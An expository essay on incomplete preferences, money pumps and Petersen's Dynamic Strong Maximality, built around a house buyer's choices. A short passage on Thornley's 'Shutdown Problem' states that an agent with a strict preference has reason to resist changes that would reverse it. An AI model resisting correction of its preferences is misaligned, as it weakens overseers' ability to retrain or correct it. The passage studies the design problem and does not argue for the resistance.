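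Even when a good contract exists, the members may fail to agree on it. John and David's bargaining range ran from 1/6 to 2/3, and if each held out for the end he preferred, they would sign nothing and keep all their gaps. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that, under their assumptions, a group could be stuck with a worse arrangement only if bargaining broke down. Commenters added that contracts can be expensive to write, and that people who hide what they know may miss deals that would benefit everyone. One commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns such failures between a buyer and a seller with private information.

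These obstacles bear on Wentworth's original question about markets. If a market's traders completed its preferences, a single utility maximiser could stand in for all of them. Wentworth and Lorell identify this maximiser with what economists call a representative agent. They say that most economists deny that real markets usually have one. If so, they reply, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. But if such gains persist, it could equally be because the contracts cost more to arrange than they are worth.

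The contract must also bind its members once the offers start to arrive. John would do better by breaking his promise if the pair is holding mushroom and the last offer is anchovy, and David would do better by breaking his if they are holding anchovy and the last offer is pepperoni. Soares thinks sufficiently good reasoners would keep to such agreements anyway. Less trustworthy members would need someone to enforce the agreement. John and David's contract only has to cover these two trades, so it is a smaller commitment than giving each person's interests the same weight in every decision.

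Wentworth and Lorell find it odd that the members plan ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade. John and David foresee that moving from mushroom to anchovy could lead to pepperoni, but without a contract they judge each offer as if it were the last. One possible explanation is that a designer does the planning and chooses the preferences of an agent that will later trade without looking ahead, or that evolution or neural network training shapes those preferences. Alternatively, the members could look ahead throughout, using the value of holding each pizza. Thornley objects that an agent able to do that could avoid the loss by following a different choice rule, without completing its preferences.

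## Does the contract argument apply to a single agent?

John and David's joint preferences have gaps because they disagree about anchovy. The buyer is one person who can't rank the cottage against the flat. *Why Not Subagents?* still extends its conclusion to agents like her, claiming that they have a reason to commit in advance to a more complete ranking or to rewrite their own preferences. This is true only if she loses something because of her gaps and filling them is the way to get it back.

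### Where the loss comes from

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that the loss comes from John and David's choice rule, which he called a "myopic veto rule". They judge each trade on its own, and either can veto it. The status quo rule makes the buyer lose out in the same way when she can reach the cheaper cottage, A-plus, only by first swapping her cottage, A, for the flat, B.

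Thornley proposed a different rule, which he named the Caprice Rule after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It picks arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. Under this rule, the buyer can't keep A, because she could have A-plus. She takes the flat, B, and can then either stay there or move on to A-plus. A contract would gain her nothing. John and David's contract leaves them less freedom than she has, because it binds them to accept pepperoni once they hold anchovy.

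The Caprice Rule lets the buyer avoid the loss without completing her preferences, but only if she sees the second swap coming. If she doesn't, Thornley argued, she still has no reason to change her preferences, because she keeps her cottage without ever learning that she could have had it for less. He compared this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The contract argument therefore applies only when a far-sighted party chooses preferences for a short-sighted one.

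Thornley also gave a counterexample in which completing the preferences doesn't help even then. Suppose the buyer will face one of two equally likely sequences of offers, without knowing which. In the first, she is offered A-plus only if she chooses the flat. In the second, she is offered B-plus, a cheaper flat, only if she chooses the cottage. If she chooses the cottage with probability *p*, her chance of following a dominated plan is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever the value of *p*. A designer who made her always choose the cottage, or always the flat, would not change that chance.

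If the first sequence has a probability of 0.6, always choosing the flat lowers her chance of following a dominated plan to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give her foresight. The change would also move probability between cottages and flats, which she can't rank, so it isn't clearly an improvement.

It is also not always worth lowering the chance of following a dominated plan. Suppose an agent with complete preferences must choose between A and A-minus, and choosing A-minus leads to an offer of A-plus 60% of the time. The agent follows a dominated plan less often if it always chooses A-minus. But if A-minus is much worse than A, and A-plus is only slightly better than A, it should still choose A. Thornley concluded that Wentworth and Lorell had shown more about the value of committing a short-sighted agent in advance than about incomplete preferences.

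However, his counterexample varies only the buyer's first choice. If she tosses a coin at both steps, she ends up with A-plus or B-plus a quarter of the time. If the designer made her always accept the cheaper home at the second step, that share would rise to a half, with the added probability coming equally from A and B. This is an improvement under every completion of her preferences. The designer would therefore have a reason to close the gaps between A-plus and B and between B-plus and A, but not the gap between A and B.

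### Small trees and large ones

Wentworth replied that foresight isn't enough, because the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know which trades it will be offered. He and David might have a good idea of the market and still not know, when someone offers them anchovy for mushroom, whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He also suspected that Thornley's examples depended on their decision trees being small. A tree with two or three choices implicitly gives every other trade a probability of zero. Wentworth noted that an agent in such a tree may be indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them, but never actively prefers to keep them. He expected this indifference to matter much less in a world with many more trades.

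Thornley responded by adding chance to the tree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if the buyer takes the flat, someone will offer her A-plus for it. She first considers how likely she would be to accept. If that likelihood is 20%, taking the flat amounts to a gamble with a 10% chance of A-plus and a 90% chance of B, which she can compare with A. The same method, backward induction, works for larger trees.

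A commenter objected that the buyer should never choose A in this tree. If she takes the flat and accepts A-plus whenever someone offers it, she gets A-plus half the time, and otherwise she gets the flat, which she doesn't consider worse than A. Thornley answered with an example about careers. An agent cares about love and money but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Working as an accountant scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a slightly better-paid accounting job scores 0 and 11, and working as a musician scores 10 and 0. The agent prefers one option to another only if it comes out ahead on both of these weightings:

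| Weighting | Accountant | Better-paid accountant | Musician | 10% better-paid accountant, 90% musician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love 0.4, money 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 4 | 4.26 |
| Love 0.6, money 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | 5.84 |

The ordinary accounting job ranks above the gamble on the first weighting and below it on the second, so the agent has no preference between them. Thornley saw nothing irrational in choosing the job.

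The commenter then tried to rebuild the contract for a single agent by keeping the chance of B the same and moving probability from A to A-plus. They later withdrew the argument after deciding that the Caprice Rule would never lead the agent to A. That is true if the agent is certain to be offered A-plus. If the offer is only possible, the rule can still permit A, and the argument has some force.

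Suppose the buyer has no preference between three plans: keep the cottage, take the flat and stay there, or take the flat and accept A-plus if someone offers it. She tosses a coin between the first two, which gives her an even chance of A or B. The third plan would have given her an even chance of A-plus or B, which is better however she feels about flats. Each plan is permissible, but tossing a coin between the first two is a mistake. She can avoid it by treating the coin toss as another plan and comparing it with the rest. This limits how she may randomise, but she still doesn't have to rank the cottage against the flat.

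Petersen answered Wentworth's point about tree size more directly. His theorems on DSM apply to trees of any size or complexity, as long as the tree faithfully represents the agent's decision problem and the agent applies the rule to it. So a large world doesn't in itself make an agent with gaps do worse. But Wentworth's remark about indifference still holds, because the theorems show that the agent can do well with its gaps, and it might do equally well without them.

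### One preference relation or several

The economics paper *Coalition preferences with independent prospects* (2017) studies groups whose members all have complete preferences. A coalition may still be unable to compare two options, and the paper looks for conditions under which agreement within smaller coalitions makes the larger one's preferences complete. When such a coalition can't compare two options, some members prefer one and some prefer the other, whereas a single agent can be unable to compare them without any such internal disagreement. One can still model the buyer as a committee, but its members wouldn't be real parties who could sign a contract.

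In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argued that building a group of subagents is different from building a single agent with incomplete preferences, and that his results concern the single agent. Wentworth thought that an argument about one could be translated into an argument about the other. In his view, if the subagents that represent an agent's preferences would trade with each other to act on a more complete ranking, the agent itself would commit to acting the same way. He added that he had never worked through the mathematics.

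Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, rather than its imagined negotiators, strictly prefers to what it would otherwise have done under DSM. He doubted that one existed, because his theorems rule out any other course of action that would predictably leave the agent better off by its own standards. The buyer with the coin comes close to being an example, because she would strictly prefer the third plan to her coin toss. But she would be committing only to a plan, which she could follow without changing her preferences.

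Another commenter thought that an agent without literal subagents could still notice that its preferences *factorise*, meaning that they consist of whatever several complete rankings agree on. It could then make trades between these rankings that gain resources overall and leave it no worse off by any of them. On this view, an agent that follows DSM can't be made better off because it is already making such trades. When the buyer gives up A for B on the way to A-plus, she acts just as a cooperating committee would. She also reliably chooses B over A at the first step, although she has no preference between them.

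Petersen replied that the buyer may finish with either A-plus or B, and has no reason to make one more likely than the other. He also pointed to his theorems, which show that there are always some options that DSM never forces the agent to choose between. The agent might always choose one, always choose the other, or alternate. He didn't think this looked like the result of a negotiation in which each side secures a share.

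Both accounts fit the first step, but they differ over the second. Petersen's agent is free to keep the flat, while a committee bound by a contract like John and David's would have to move on to A-plus. The commenter has shown that an agent without subagents can make a trade that looks like cooperation between subagents. To show that the agent will complete its preferences, the commenter would also need to explain why it would give up its freedom to choose at the second step.

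### What a deal with oneself requires

Some obstacles to a contract are smaller for one agent than for a group. John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, but the buyer has only one set of beliefs, at least if they are precise. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assumes precise beliefs for simplicity, although its framework, taken from Bradley, also allows an agent to have several probability functions at once. If the buyer has no single probability for the offer of A-plus, her completions may be paired with different probabilities, and there may be no terms that are acceptable on every completion, just as there may be none that both John and David accept.

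The buyer also has less trouble keeping a promise than John does. John loses utility by keeping his, so he has a motive to back out. If the buyer has promised to move from A to B, she can do so without acting against any preference. The same is true if she stays at A, so she still needs some reason to keep her promise. Gustafsson could object to such a promise as he did to Thornley's policy, since both rule out options because of what happened earlier, even though those options are no worse than the others still available.

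The parties to her contract are harder to identify. If the buyer is choosing among A, A-minus and B, three of the five completions of her preferences put A above B and only one puts B above A. If A-plus replaces A-minus, three put B above A and only one puts A above B. So if each completion had a vote, her choice between A and B would depend on which other cottage was available. Wentworth thought he did not need the full set of completions, because a smaller set can represent the same preferences. For the buyer, two are enough, one that ranks the flat first and one that ranks it last, so A and B would get one vote each.

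John and David can each veto a trade, and each is better or worse off depending on which pizza he gets. A completion of the buyer's preferences, by contrast, is only one way she might have ranked her options. She wrongs nobody by ignoring it, and it can block a trade only if her choice rule lets it. The contract argument therefore needs a reason for her to treat these possible rankings as parties with claims, and it isn't enough that they represent her preferences.

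A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that an agent or group might have preferences about the bargaining process itself, such as wanting to avoid the trouble of making a deal or disliking settling things at random. The buyer might hate letting a random draw decide whether she will be a country person or a city person. If she minded enough, she would prefer to keep the gaps in her preferences even if the deal would get her a better home on average.

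### Completing preferences from outside

A designer doesn't need the agent's consent to complete its preferences. Thornley accepted that a designer could do this to a short-sighted agent, and that training might make it hard to avoid. But he said this differs from the usual argument against incomplete preferences, in which a capable agent sees that it is losing out and changes its own preferences.

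Training that penalises lost gains could also teach an agent to look ahead. One commenter found it odd to imagine training that taught an agent to avoid dominated plans but not to look ahead, since foresight helps in so many settings. An agent with foresight could avoid the loss by planning, so there would be less pressure to fill the gaps in its preferences.

A designer may also want the gaps. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences. But the designer can't count on the agent to protect its gaps. As Thornley acknowledged in his exchange with Wentworth, an agent that prefers one option to another has a reason to resist any change that would reverse the preference, because it would then choose what it now considers worse. The buyer has no such reason to resist coming to prefer the cottage to the flat, because she would only choose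 something she was already willing to choose.

Thornley was still looking for a solution in 2023. He cited Tim L. Williamson's argument that filling a gap in its preferences can lead an agent to make other choices that look bad from its current point of view, but the short version hadn't convinced him and he hadn't yet read the long version. He also considered training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

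## Which gaps survive when an agent can see all its future choices?

Even if nobody rewrites the buyer's preferences, she might close the gaps in them herself by planning well. To be sure she doesn't overpay for the cottage, she has to rule out some plans, and each one she rules out leaves her less freedom. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines how far such planning closes the gaps when an agent knows its whole decision tree. Petersen wrote it partly to answer Wentworth and Lorell, whom he takes to claim that preference gaps lead agents to follow dominated plans. He proves that an agent with gaps can avoid such plans, and argues that avoiding them doesn't complete its preferences.

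Petersen uses two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, meaning its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Every opportunistic agent is therefore unexploitable. A buyer who waits and then takes the more expensive cottage may be unexploitable, but she is not opportunistic.

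### Consistency without transitivity

Most of Petersen's results don't require transitive preferences. Like Bradley, he requires only *Suzumura consistency*, the condition under which a completion exists. Suppose an agent finds *x*₁ at least as good as *x*₂, *x*₂ at least as good as *x*₃, and so on down to *x*ₙ. Suzumura consistency requires that the agent not strictly prefer *x*ₙ to *x*₁. Transitivity also requires that it find *x*₁ at least as good as *x*ₙ, so the agent must be able to compare the two. If the agent's preferences are complete, the two conditions are equivalent.

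Bradley's teacher meets the weaker condition. She ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but can't compare Ann with Carol. If she has one prize to award, maximality allows her to give it to Ann or Carol, since she doesn't prefer anyone to either of them. Bradley thinks it should go to Ann, because the teacher considers Carol exactly as good as Bob, and she can't choose Bob when Ann is better.

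Bradley therefore proposes a rule called *strong maximality*. The agent first eliminates any option if it strictly prefers another available one. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until no more drop out. In general, if an agent prefers x to z, is indifferent between y and z, and can't compare x with y, maximality keeps both x and y, while strong maximality keeps only x. The result depends on which options are available. If Bob were not a candidate, the teacher could give the prize to either Ann or Carol.

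One might object that this rule brings transitivity back by treating a chain of ties as a single tie. Bradley thinks the step-by-step elimination should ease this worry, since each step is reasonable in itself. The teacher also never has to rank Ann above Carol.

Bradley proves that, with a finite set of options, strong maximality always permits at least one choice if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Otherwise, the rule can eliminate every option. Suppose an agent finds *x*₁ at least as good as *x*₂ and *x*₂ at least as good as *x*₃, but strictly prefers *x*₃ to *x*₁. The rule eliminates *x*₁ because *x*₃ is better. It then eliminates *x*₂ because *x*₁ is at least as good, and *x*₃ because *x*₂ is at least as good.

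If an agent's preferences are transitive, maximality and strong maximality permit the same options. A teacher with transitive preferences would prefer Ann to Carol, so even ordinary maximality would rule Carol out. The buyer's preferences are transitive, so the difference between the two rules doesn't affect her.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong maximality alone doesn't make the buyer opportunistic. Once she has turned down the cottage, A, she prefers nothing that remains to the dearer version, A-minus. Petersen's DSM adds a condition about the past. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if

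- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

For condition (b) to exclude A-minus, "more choiceworthy" must mean that strong maximality permitted the flat, B, at an earlier node but didn't permit A-minus. The phrase can't mean "strictly preferred", because the buyer has never preferred B to A-minus.

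In the single-souring tree, DSM gives these results:

| Plan | Today | Tomorrow, if she has waited |
|---|---|---|
| Sign today for A | Permissible | No longer available |
| Wait, then take B | Permissible | Permissible |
| Wait, then take A-minus | Fails (a), because A is better | Meets (a) but fails (b), because B was permissible today and A-minus was not |

The buyer therefore has two permissible plans, to sign today or to wait and take the flat. Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than a refused option gives the same result, but it can differ from DSM if she makes a mistake. For example, she might turn down A and then carelessly let the flat go too, leaving only A-minus and an even more expensive cottage. Thornley's policy would rule out both. DSM permits A-minus, because the more expensive cottage fails condition (a) and so can't rule out A-minus under condition (b). Condition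 (b) only decides between plans that the agent's present preferences already permit, so DSM never makes an agent choose against a strict preference.

### Avoiding dominated plans by looking ahead

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should make choices in a decision tree, so Petersen gives separate results for different approaches. The first, Proposition 1, is that a myopic agent that uses strong maximality and faces no chance events is unexploitable if its preferences are Suzumura consistent. To force a trade, a money pump must offer the agent something it strictly prefers to what it has. If a series of such trades left the agent worse off than at the start, its preferences would form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. This result requires no foresight, but it covers only forcing money pumps.

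A naive agent looks ahead but may change its plan at every node. Proposition 2 states that, if the agent uses DSM and there are no chance events, it will still accept the rest of any plan it accepted earlier. Any continuation it accepts later is also part of a plan it would have accepted earlier. The agent can reach all and only the endpoints that are strongly maximal in the whole tree, so it never follows a dominated plan, even if it changes its plan along the way.

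Each half of this result relies on a different part of DSM. As the agent moves through a tree, it loses options but never gains any. Bradley shows that strong maximality satisfies *set contraction*, which means that an option permissible on a long menu remains permissible on any shorter menu that includes it. The buyer's plan to take the flat therefore can't become unacceptable while she carries it out. A bad plan could still become acceptable once a better one is gone, as A-minus does when she turns down A. Condition (b) prevents this, because the plan she is following is still available and was permissible when the bad plan was not.

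Proposition 3 extends the result to trees with chance events under three assumptions. The agent must value a plan by the probability-weighted average of what may follow. Its preference between any two plans must stay the same as it moves through the tree. The probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Then an undominated plan can't contain a dominated continuation. If it did, the agent could improve the whole plan by replacing that continuation, since the other branches and all the probabilities would stay the same.

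The reverse does not hold, because undominated continuations can add up to a dominated plan. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which homes the buyer is offered. She scores each home for quiet and for company, and prefers one plan to another only if its average score is at least as high on both counts and higher on one. On heads, she can choose a remote cottage (quiet 3, company 0) or a suburban flat (quiet 0, company 1). On tails, she can choose a roadside cottage (quiet 1, company 0) or a central flat (quiet 0, company 3). Neither home on offer dominates the other, whichever way the coin lands. But the plan of taking the suburban flat on heads and the roadside cottage on tails averages 0.5 on both counts, while the plan of taking the remote cottage on heads and the central flat on tails averages 1.5 on both.

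| If heads | If tails | Average quiet | Average company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote cottage | Roadside cottage | 2 | 0 |
| Remote cottage | Central flat | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Suburban flat | Central flat | 0 | 2 |
| Suburban flat | Roadside cottage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the buyer has a preference gap between the two homes on offer. But planning to take the suburban flat on heads and the roadside cottage on tails offers a worse flat and a worse cottage than planning to take the remote cottage on heads and the central flat on tails. At the start, DSM permits every plan except the first of these, which is dominated by the second.

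To benefit from this, the buyer has to keep to one permissible plan however the coin lands. If she only checks, after the toss, that some permissible plan includes the home she wants, she could still follow the dominated plan, because the suburban flat on heads and the roadside cottage on tails would each pass that check. DSM allows her to choose either home on heads and either home on tails, but it rules out some combinations of these choices.

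### Working backwards from the end

For sophisticated agents, Petersen uses Rabinowicz's method of splitting the problem. In the single-souring tree, a buyer who uses maximality considers two cases. If she would choose A-minus tomorrow, she should sign for A today. If she would choose B tomorrow, she may either sign or wait. Comparing the solutions leaves her with A and B. But if she waits, maximality will again permit A-minus tomorrow, so her choice rule doesn't require her to follow through on the plan to choose B.

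Proposition 4 states a different problem, which is that strong maximality with backward induction and splitting doesn't guarantee opportunism for agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent. Petersen gives two reasons: backward induction compares options locally, and strong maximality violates *set expansion*. Set expansion requires that if two options are permissible and one remains permissible when more options are added, the other does too. The teacher's prize violates this principle. The teacher may choose either Ann or Carol when they are the only candidates, but adding Bob rules out Carol but not Ann.

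A small tree shows how these two features can cause a problem together. Suppose the teacher can either give Carol the prize now or hold a final round between Ann and Bob. She would choose Ann in the final round, so there is no tie to split. Working backwards, she compares Carol with Ann and finds both permissible. But when she considers all three candidates at once, strong maximality permits only Ann, because Carol's tie with Bob counts against Carol. Backward induction removes Bob before that tie is considered.

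This is a mild failure, because the teacher doesn't consider Carol worse than Ann. It also depends on her preferences being intransitive. In an Oxford seminar, Petersen (2024) presented a related result that ordinary maximality, combined with standard backward induction, doesn't guarantee that an agent's later choices agree with its earlier ones, even if its preferences are acyclic. The PhilPeople abstract of his later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, describes the most permissive choice rule suitable for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

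An agent that uses DSM avoids the teacher's mistake. At the start, DSM compares Carol with every available plan, including the one that ends with Bob, and so rules her out. By Proposition 5, if there are no chance events, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences that uses DSM with backward induction and splitting will reach a strongly maximal endpoint. Suzumura consistency ensures that the tree has at least one such endpoint, and set contraction ensures that it remains acceptable at each node leading to it. If an inferior endpoint becomes acceptable along the way, condition (b) excludes it.

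Proposition 6 adds chance events and, unlike the result for naive agents, allows their probabilities to depend on the agent's later plans. Petersen's example is a version of Newcomb's problem devised by Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus. In the basic form of such problems, a predictor puts a large sum in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum behind. The agent sees what is in the box before choosing. The chance of finding the box full therefore depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full.

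A sophisticated agent can deal with this because it considers only plans that it would carry out. If it would take both sums on seeing a full box, it can't plan to leave the smaller one, even though being able to do so might make it richer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore guarantees only that the agent will follow the best of its feasible plans, in the sense of strong maximality. An agent with complete preferences faces the same limit, so preference gaps don't cause the loss.

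Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute agents, because they keep to their original plan and so never follow a plan that looked worse earlier.

These results seem to conflict with Thornley's view that agents with gaps must be resolute to avoid being money-pumped. Thornley accepts that sophisticated agents avoid the single-souring pump but, citing Gustafsson, says they follow dominated plans in other pumps. The conclusions differ because the agents use different choice rules. Maximality alone gives an agent no reason to choose between permissible options based on what it passed up earlier. Petersen's sophisticated agents use DSM, whose condition (b) makes their earlier options matter.

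Whether this makes them resolute depends on the definition. Petersen describes a resolute agent as one that carries out its plan even if that means acting against its preferences at a later node. DSM never requires this. But a buyer who refuses A-minus tomorrow only because A was available today is resolute in a weaker sense, since she would have been free to take A-minus if she had faced no earlier choice. Thornley and Petersen agree that an agent with gaps needs some resoluteness in this weaker sense. Gustafsson's objection to Thornley's policy, that an option no longer available gives the buyer no reason to refuse A-minus, therefore applies to DSM too. Petersen's theorems show how well she can do by following the rule, but they don't answer that objection.

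### Why more choices don't close more gaps

Petersen counts an agent as trammelled if repeated choice shrinks the set of options permissible for it. In a section written with Eric Chen, he argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree. Suppose the buyer chooses between A and B, then has many chances to swap one for the other. Every plan ends with either A or B, and she has no preference between them, so DSM, which restricts only the final outcome, permits every plan. She can choose A first and still end up with B.

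In a tree without chance events, the permissible endpoints are those that are strongly maximal among all the endpoints. Adding choices may create more plans that lead to the cottage, but it doesn't change which endpoints are permissible unless it also adds or removes endpoints.

Suppose Rosa knows from the start that she can trade her way to any of the three cottages and two flats. DSM permits her to end up with A3, the best cottage, or B2, the best flat. It rules out the other three homes immediately, whereas under Thornley's policy she lost her freedom gradually. She may still hold A1 for a while, as long as she then moves on to A3 or B2. Five of her six gaps involve at least one home she can't end up with, so they no longer give her a free choice of where to finish. The sixth gap, between A3 and B2, survives, as it did under Thornley's policy.

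The same reasoning applies to the single-souring tree. A buyer who has waited must take the flat rather than A-minus, and an observer could predict this from a completion that ranks the flat first. Petersen and Chen reply that A-minus was never permissible, so by waiting she lost none of the freedom she had. They compare her to a hungry and thirsty mule standing five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can tell which it will reach. But it was free to choose either, and its first steps don't show that it prefers one to the other.

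The agent may also face new choices when it reaches what looked like the end of its tree. If it had given these choices some probability, they were already in the tree after a chance event, and its plan covered them. If it had given them no probability, the argument doesn't apply.

Petersen says that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. His theorems establish which plans remain acceptable as the agent moves through its tree, but not that an agent is free of trammelling whenever its set of permissible options stays the same. Wentworth objects that such an agent has only done its trammelling at the start. Petersen suggests that sceptical readers could instead adapt the theorems he proves for agents that don't foresee all their choices.

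He also gives an example of sequential choice that no complete ranking predicts correctly. In a version with houses, the buyer wants two holiday homes, one this year and one next year. This year she can buy a cottage at full price or a flat at €500 off. Next year she can buy a similar cottage at €500 off or a similar flat at full price. She values the two purchases separately and can't rank cottages against flats at any of these prices.

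| This year | Next year | Permissible at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-price cottage | Discounted cottage | Yes |
| Discounted flat | Discounted cottage | Yes |
| Discounted flat | Full-price flat | Yes |
| Full-price cottage | Full-price flat | No, because she could have one of each for €1,000 less |

A complete ranking would have to treat all three permissible plans as equally good. Two of them include the discounted cottage next year, so the ranking must treat the full-price cottage and the discounted flat as equally good. Two include the discounted flat this year, so it must also treat the discounted cottage and the full-price flat as equally good. But the buyer prefers the discounted cottage to the full-price one, so the ranking would place the full-price flat above the discounted flat, even though she prefers to pay less.

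If she buys the discounted flat this year, she will still be free to buy either home next year. If she buys the full-price cottage this year, DSM will require her to buy the discounted cottage next year, even though she has no preference between it and the flat.

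## What happens when options appear that the agent did not foresee?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen and Chen's argument against trammelling covers only offers to which the agent assigned some probability. But an agent can overlook a possibility altogether. The buyer may sign for the flat without ever considering that the seller might later let her exchange it. *Awareness growth* is the discovery of choices or options to which the agent had assigned no probability at all.

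### Foreseen and unforeseen offers

Suppose the buyer can have either the cottage at a reduced price, A-plus, or the flat, B, and takes the flat. The seller then offers to exchange it for the cottage at the ordinary price, A. She prefers A-plus to A and can't rank B against either. Whether she may accept depends on what she expected when she took the flat.

If she had allowed for the offer, DSM settled the matter at the start. Suppose she again compares plans by their average scores for quiet and for company. Saving €500 adds a point to each score, because she can spend the money on either.

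| Plan | Average quiet | Average company |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A-plus | 11 | 1 |
| Take the flat and keep it | 0 | 10 |
| Take the flat and accept A if offered, with the offer 95% likely | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the flat and accept A if offered, with the offer 1% likely | 0.1 | 9.9 |

If she was 95% sure the offer would come, A-plus beat the plan of accepting it, so she was never free to follow that plan. If she thought the offer only 1% likely, the plan was permissible, and she may accept A when the offer comes. In both cases the offer leaves her as free as she was at the start. Petersen's example of a foreseen offer resembles the first case, since A-plus rules out A from the beginning.

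If she didn't foresee the offer of A, her plan didn't cover it. She first compared A-plus with B, and now she compares B with A. Petersen treats these as two separate decision problems, each of which, on its own, allows her to choose either option. But if she accepts A, she ends up with a worse home than A-plus, which she turned down. If she always refuses A for this reason, her earlier choice determines which of two options she takes, even though she can't rank them. Petersen and Chen's defence doesn't help here, because it relied on A having been impermissible from the start, and she had never considered A. Petersen accepts that one could call this trammelling.

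### New routes to old outcomes

Some discoveries only give the agent new ways to reach outcomes it already knew about. By Petersen's Proposition 7, such discoveries never take away a free choice if the tree has no chance events. Suppose the buyer picks A from a menu of A, A-minus and B, and then learns that she can exchange it for either of the other two. She may still end up with A or B but not A-minus, just as before the discovery.

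The proof relies on set contraction. Every outcome the buyer can still reach was on her original menu, so if A and B were both permissible on that menu, both remain permissible while available. DSM's condition about the past can't exclude either, because neither was ever less choiceworthy than the other.

### New outcomes

An agent that discovers new outcomes may learn that it made a mistake. Suppose the buyer can sign for A today or wait, and believes that waiting leads only to the flat. In fact, waiting would also let her buy A-plus. If she signs today, she will regret it when she finds out. An agent that ranked A and B equally could make the same mistake, so Petersen attributes such losses to ignorance rather than incomplete preferences.

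Intransitive preferences can cause a loss that ignorance doesn't fully explain. Suppose Bradley's teacher, who can't compare Ann with Carol, thinks they are the only candidates and chooses Carol. She then discovers that she could switch the prize to Bob, whom she ranks level with Carol but below Ann. Of the three, strong maximality permits only Ann, whom she can no longer choose. If she had completed her preferences, she would have ranked Ann above Carol and chosen her. Petersen uses a case like this to justify assuming transitivity in the results that follow.

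Petersen then extends DSM to cover discoveries. Under the extended rule, *Global-DSM*, the agent attaches the newly discovered tree to the old one at the point it has reached. An option is permissible if and only if

- (i) it is strongly maximal among the options available now, and
- (ii) no other option that meets condition (i) was more choiceworthy at the start of the joined tree.

The joined tree leaves out the branches that might have followed the options the agent declined. The agent can no longer reach them, and including them would sometimes leave the rule without an answer.

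In the buyer's case, the joined tree contains A-plus, B and A. Strong maximality permits A-plus and B at the start of this tree, but not A. After the discovery she must choose between B and A, and both meet condition (i). A fails condition (ii), because B was permissible at the start and A was not. She must therefore refuse A and keep the flat.

Global-DSM treats A as if the buyer could always have been certain of getting it. Oddly, this means that a buyer who thought the offer 1% likely may accept A, while one who never thought of it must refuse. Accepting would leave either buyer with a worse cottage than the one she turned down. The first could at least defend that result as part of a gamble that A-plus did not beat, whereas the second never weighed a gamble.

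### The free choices that survive

Petersen identifies some gaps that survive awareness growth, though he doesn't claim that all do. Proposition 8 assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. Under those assumptions, an agent following Global-DSM stays free to choose among the available options if it can't compare any two of them and there is no option it strictly prefers to any of them. The second condition covers every option over which the agent has preferences, including those it will never meet. The proof is that the agent would have to rule out one of the available options only if the joined tree contained a better one, and no better one exists.

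Petersen estimates how many options meet this condition by sorting them into *comparability classes*. Each class is a set of options that are all comparable with one another and with nothing outside the set. Rosa's five homes form two classes, the three cottages and the two flats. Options can be sorted this way only if comparability is transitive, meaning that if X is comparable with Y and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z.

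By Proposition 9, an agent following Global-DSM always stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are comparability classes, because no discovery can exclude the best option in each class. Anything better than Rosa's best cottage would have to be comparable with it, and would therefore be a cottage, but no cottage is better than the best one. The same reasoning applies to the best flat. There may be more protected options than classes, because two cottages could tie for best.

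Corollary 2 applies this to particular menus. If the best options of four classes are all available, the agent is free to choose among at least four options. The result can also be used to reply to anyone who, like Wentworth, thinks an agent can be trammelled in a tree it fully foresees. Petersen points out that a choice that stays free under Global-DSM after a discovery would also stay free under DSM in a known tree. So even on a stricter definition of trammelling, Rosa remains free to choose between A3 and B2.

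A larger example shows how much the guarantee leaves out. Suppose the buyer is considering cottages, flats and houseboats, each at three prices. She prefers a cheaper home to a more expensive one of the same type, but can't rank homes of different types at any of these prices. The nine homes form three classes, with 27 gaps between them. The three gaps between the cheapest homes of each type are safe, but each of the other 24 could close. If she turned down the cheapest cottage for the mid-priced flat, and then discovered that she could exchange the flat for the mid-priced cottage, she would have to refuse.

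Not all 24 can close at once. Global-DSM closes a gap only if it excludes one of the two homes and not the other. The number of closed gaps therefore depends on which homes have appeared in the joined tree:

| Cheapest homes that have appeared | Gaps closed | Gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no mid-priced ones either | 0 | 27 |
| Cottage | 12 | 15 |
| Cottage and flat | 16 | 11 |
| Cottage, flat and houseboat | 12 | 15 |

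Once the cheapest cottage has appeared, the buyer chooses any flat or houseboat over the two more expensive cottages, which closes 12 gaps. When the cheapest flat appears as well, she also chooses any houseboat or the cheapest cottage over the more expensive flats. But four of the gaps between cottages and flats reopen. If she now had to choose between a more expensive cottage and a more expensive flat, she would have seen something better than each, so that wouldn't favor either one. Under Thornley's policy, by contrast, an agent that had turned down the cheapest cottage and the cheapest flat would refuse both of the more expensive homes.

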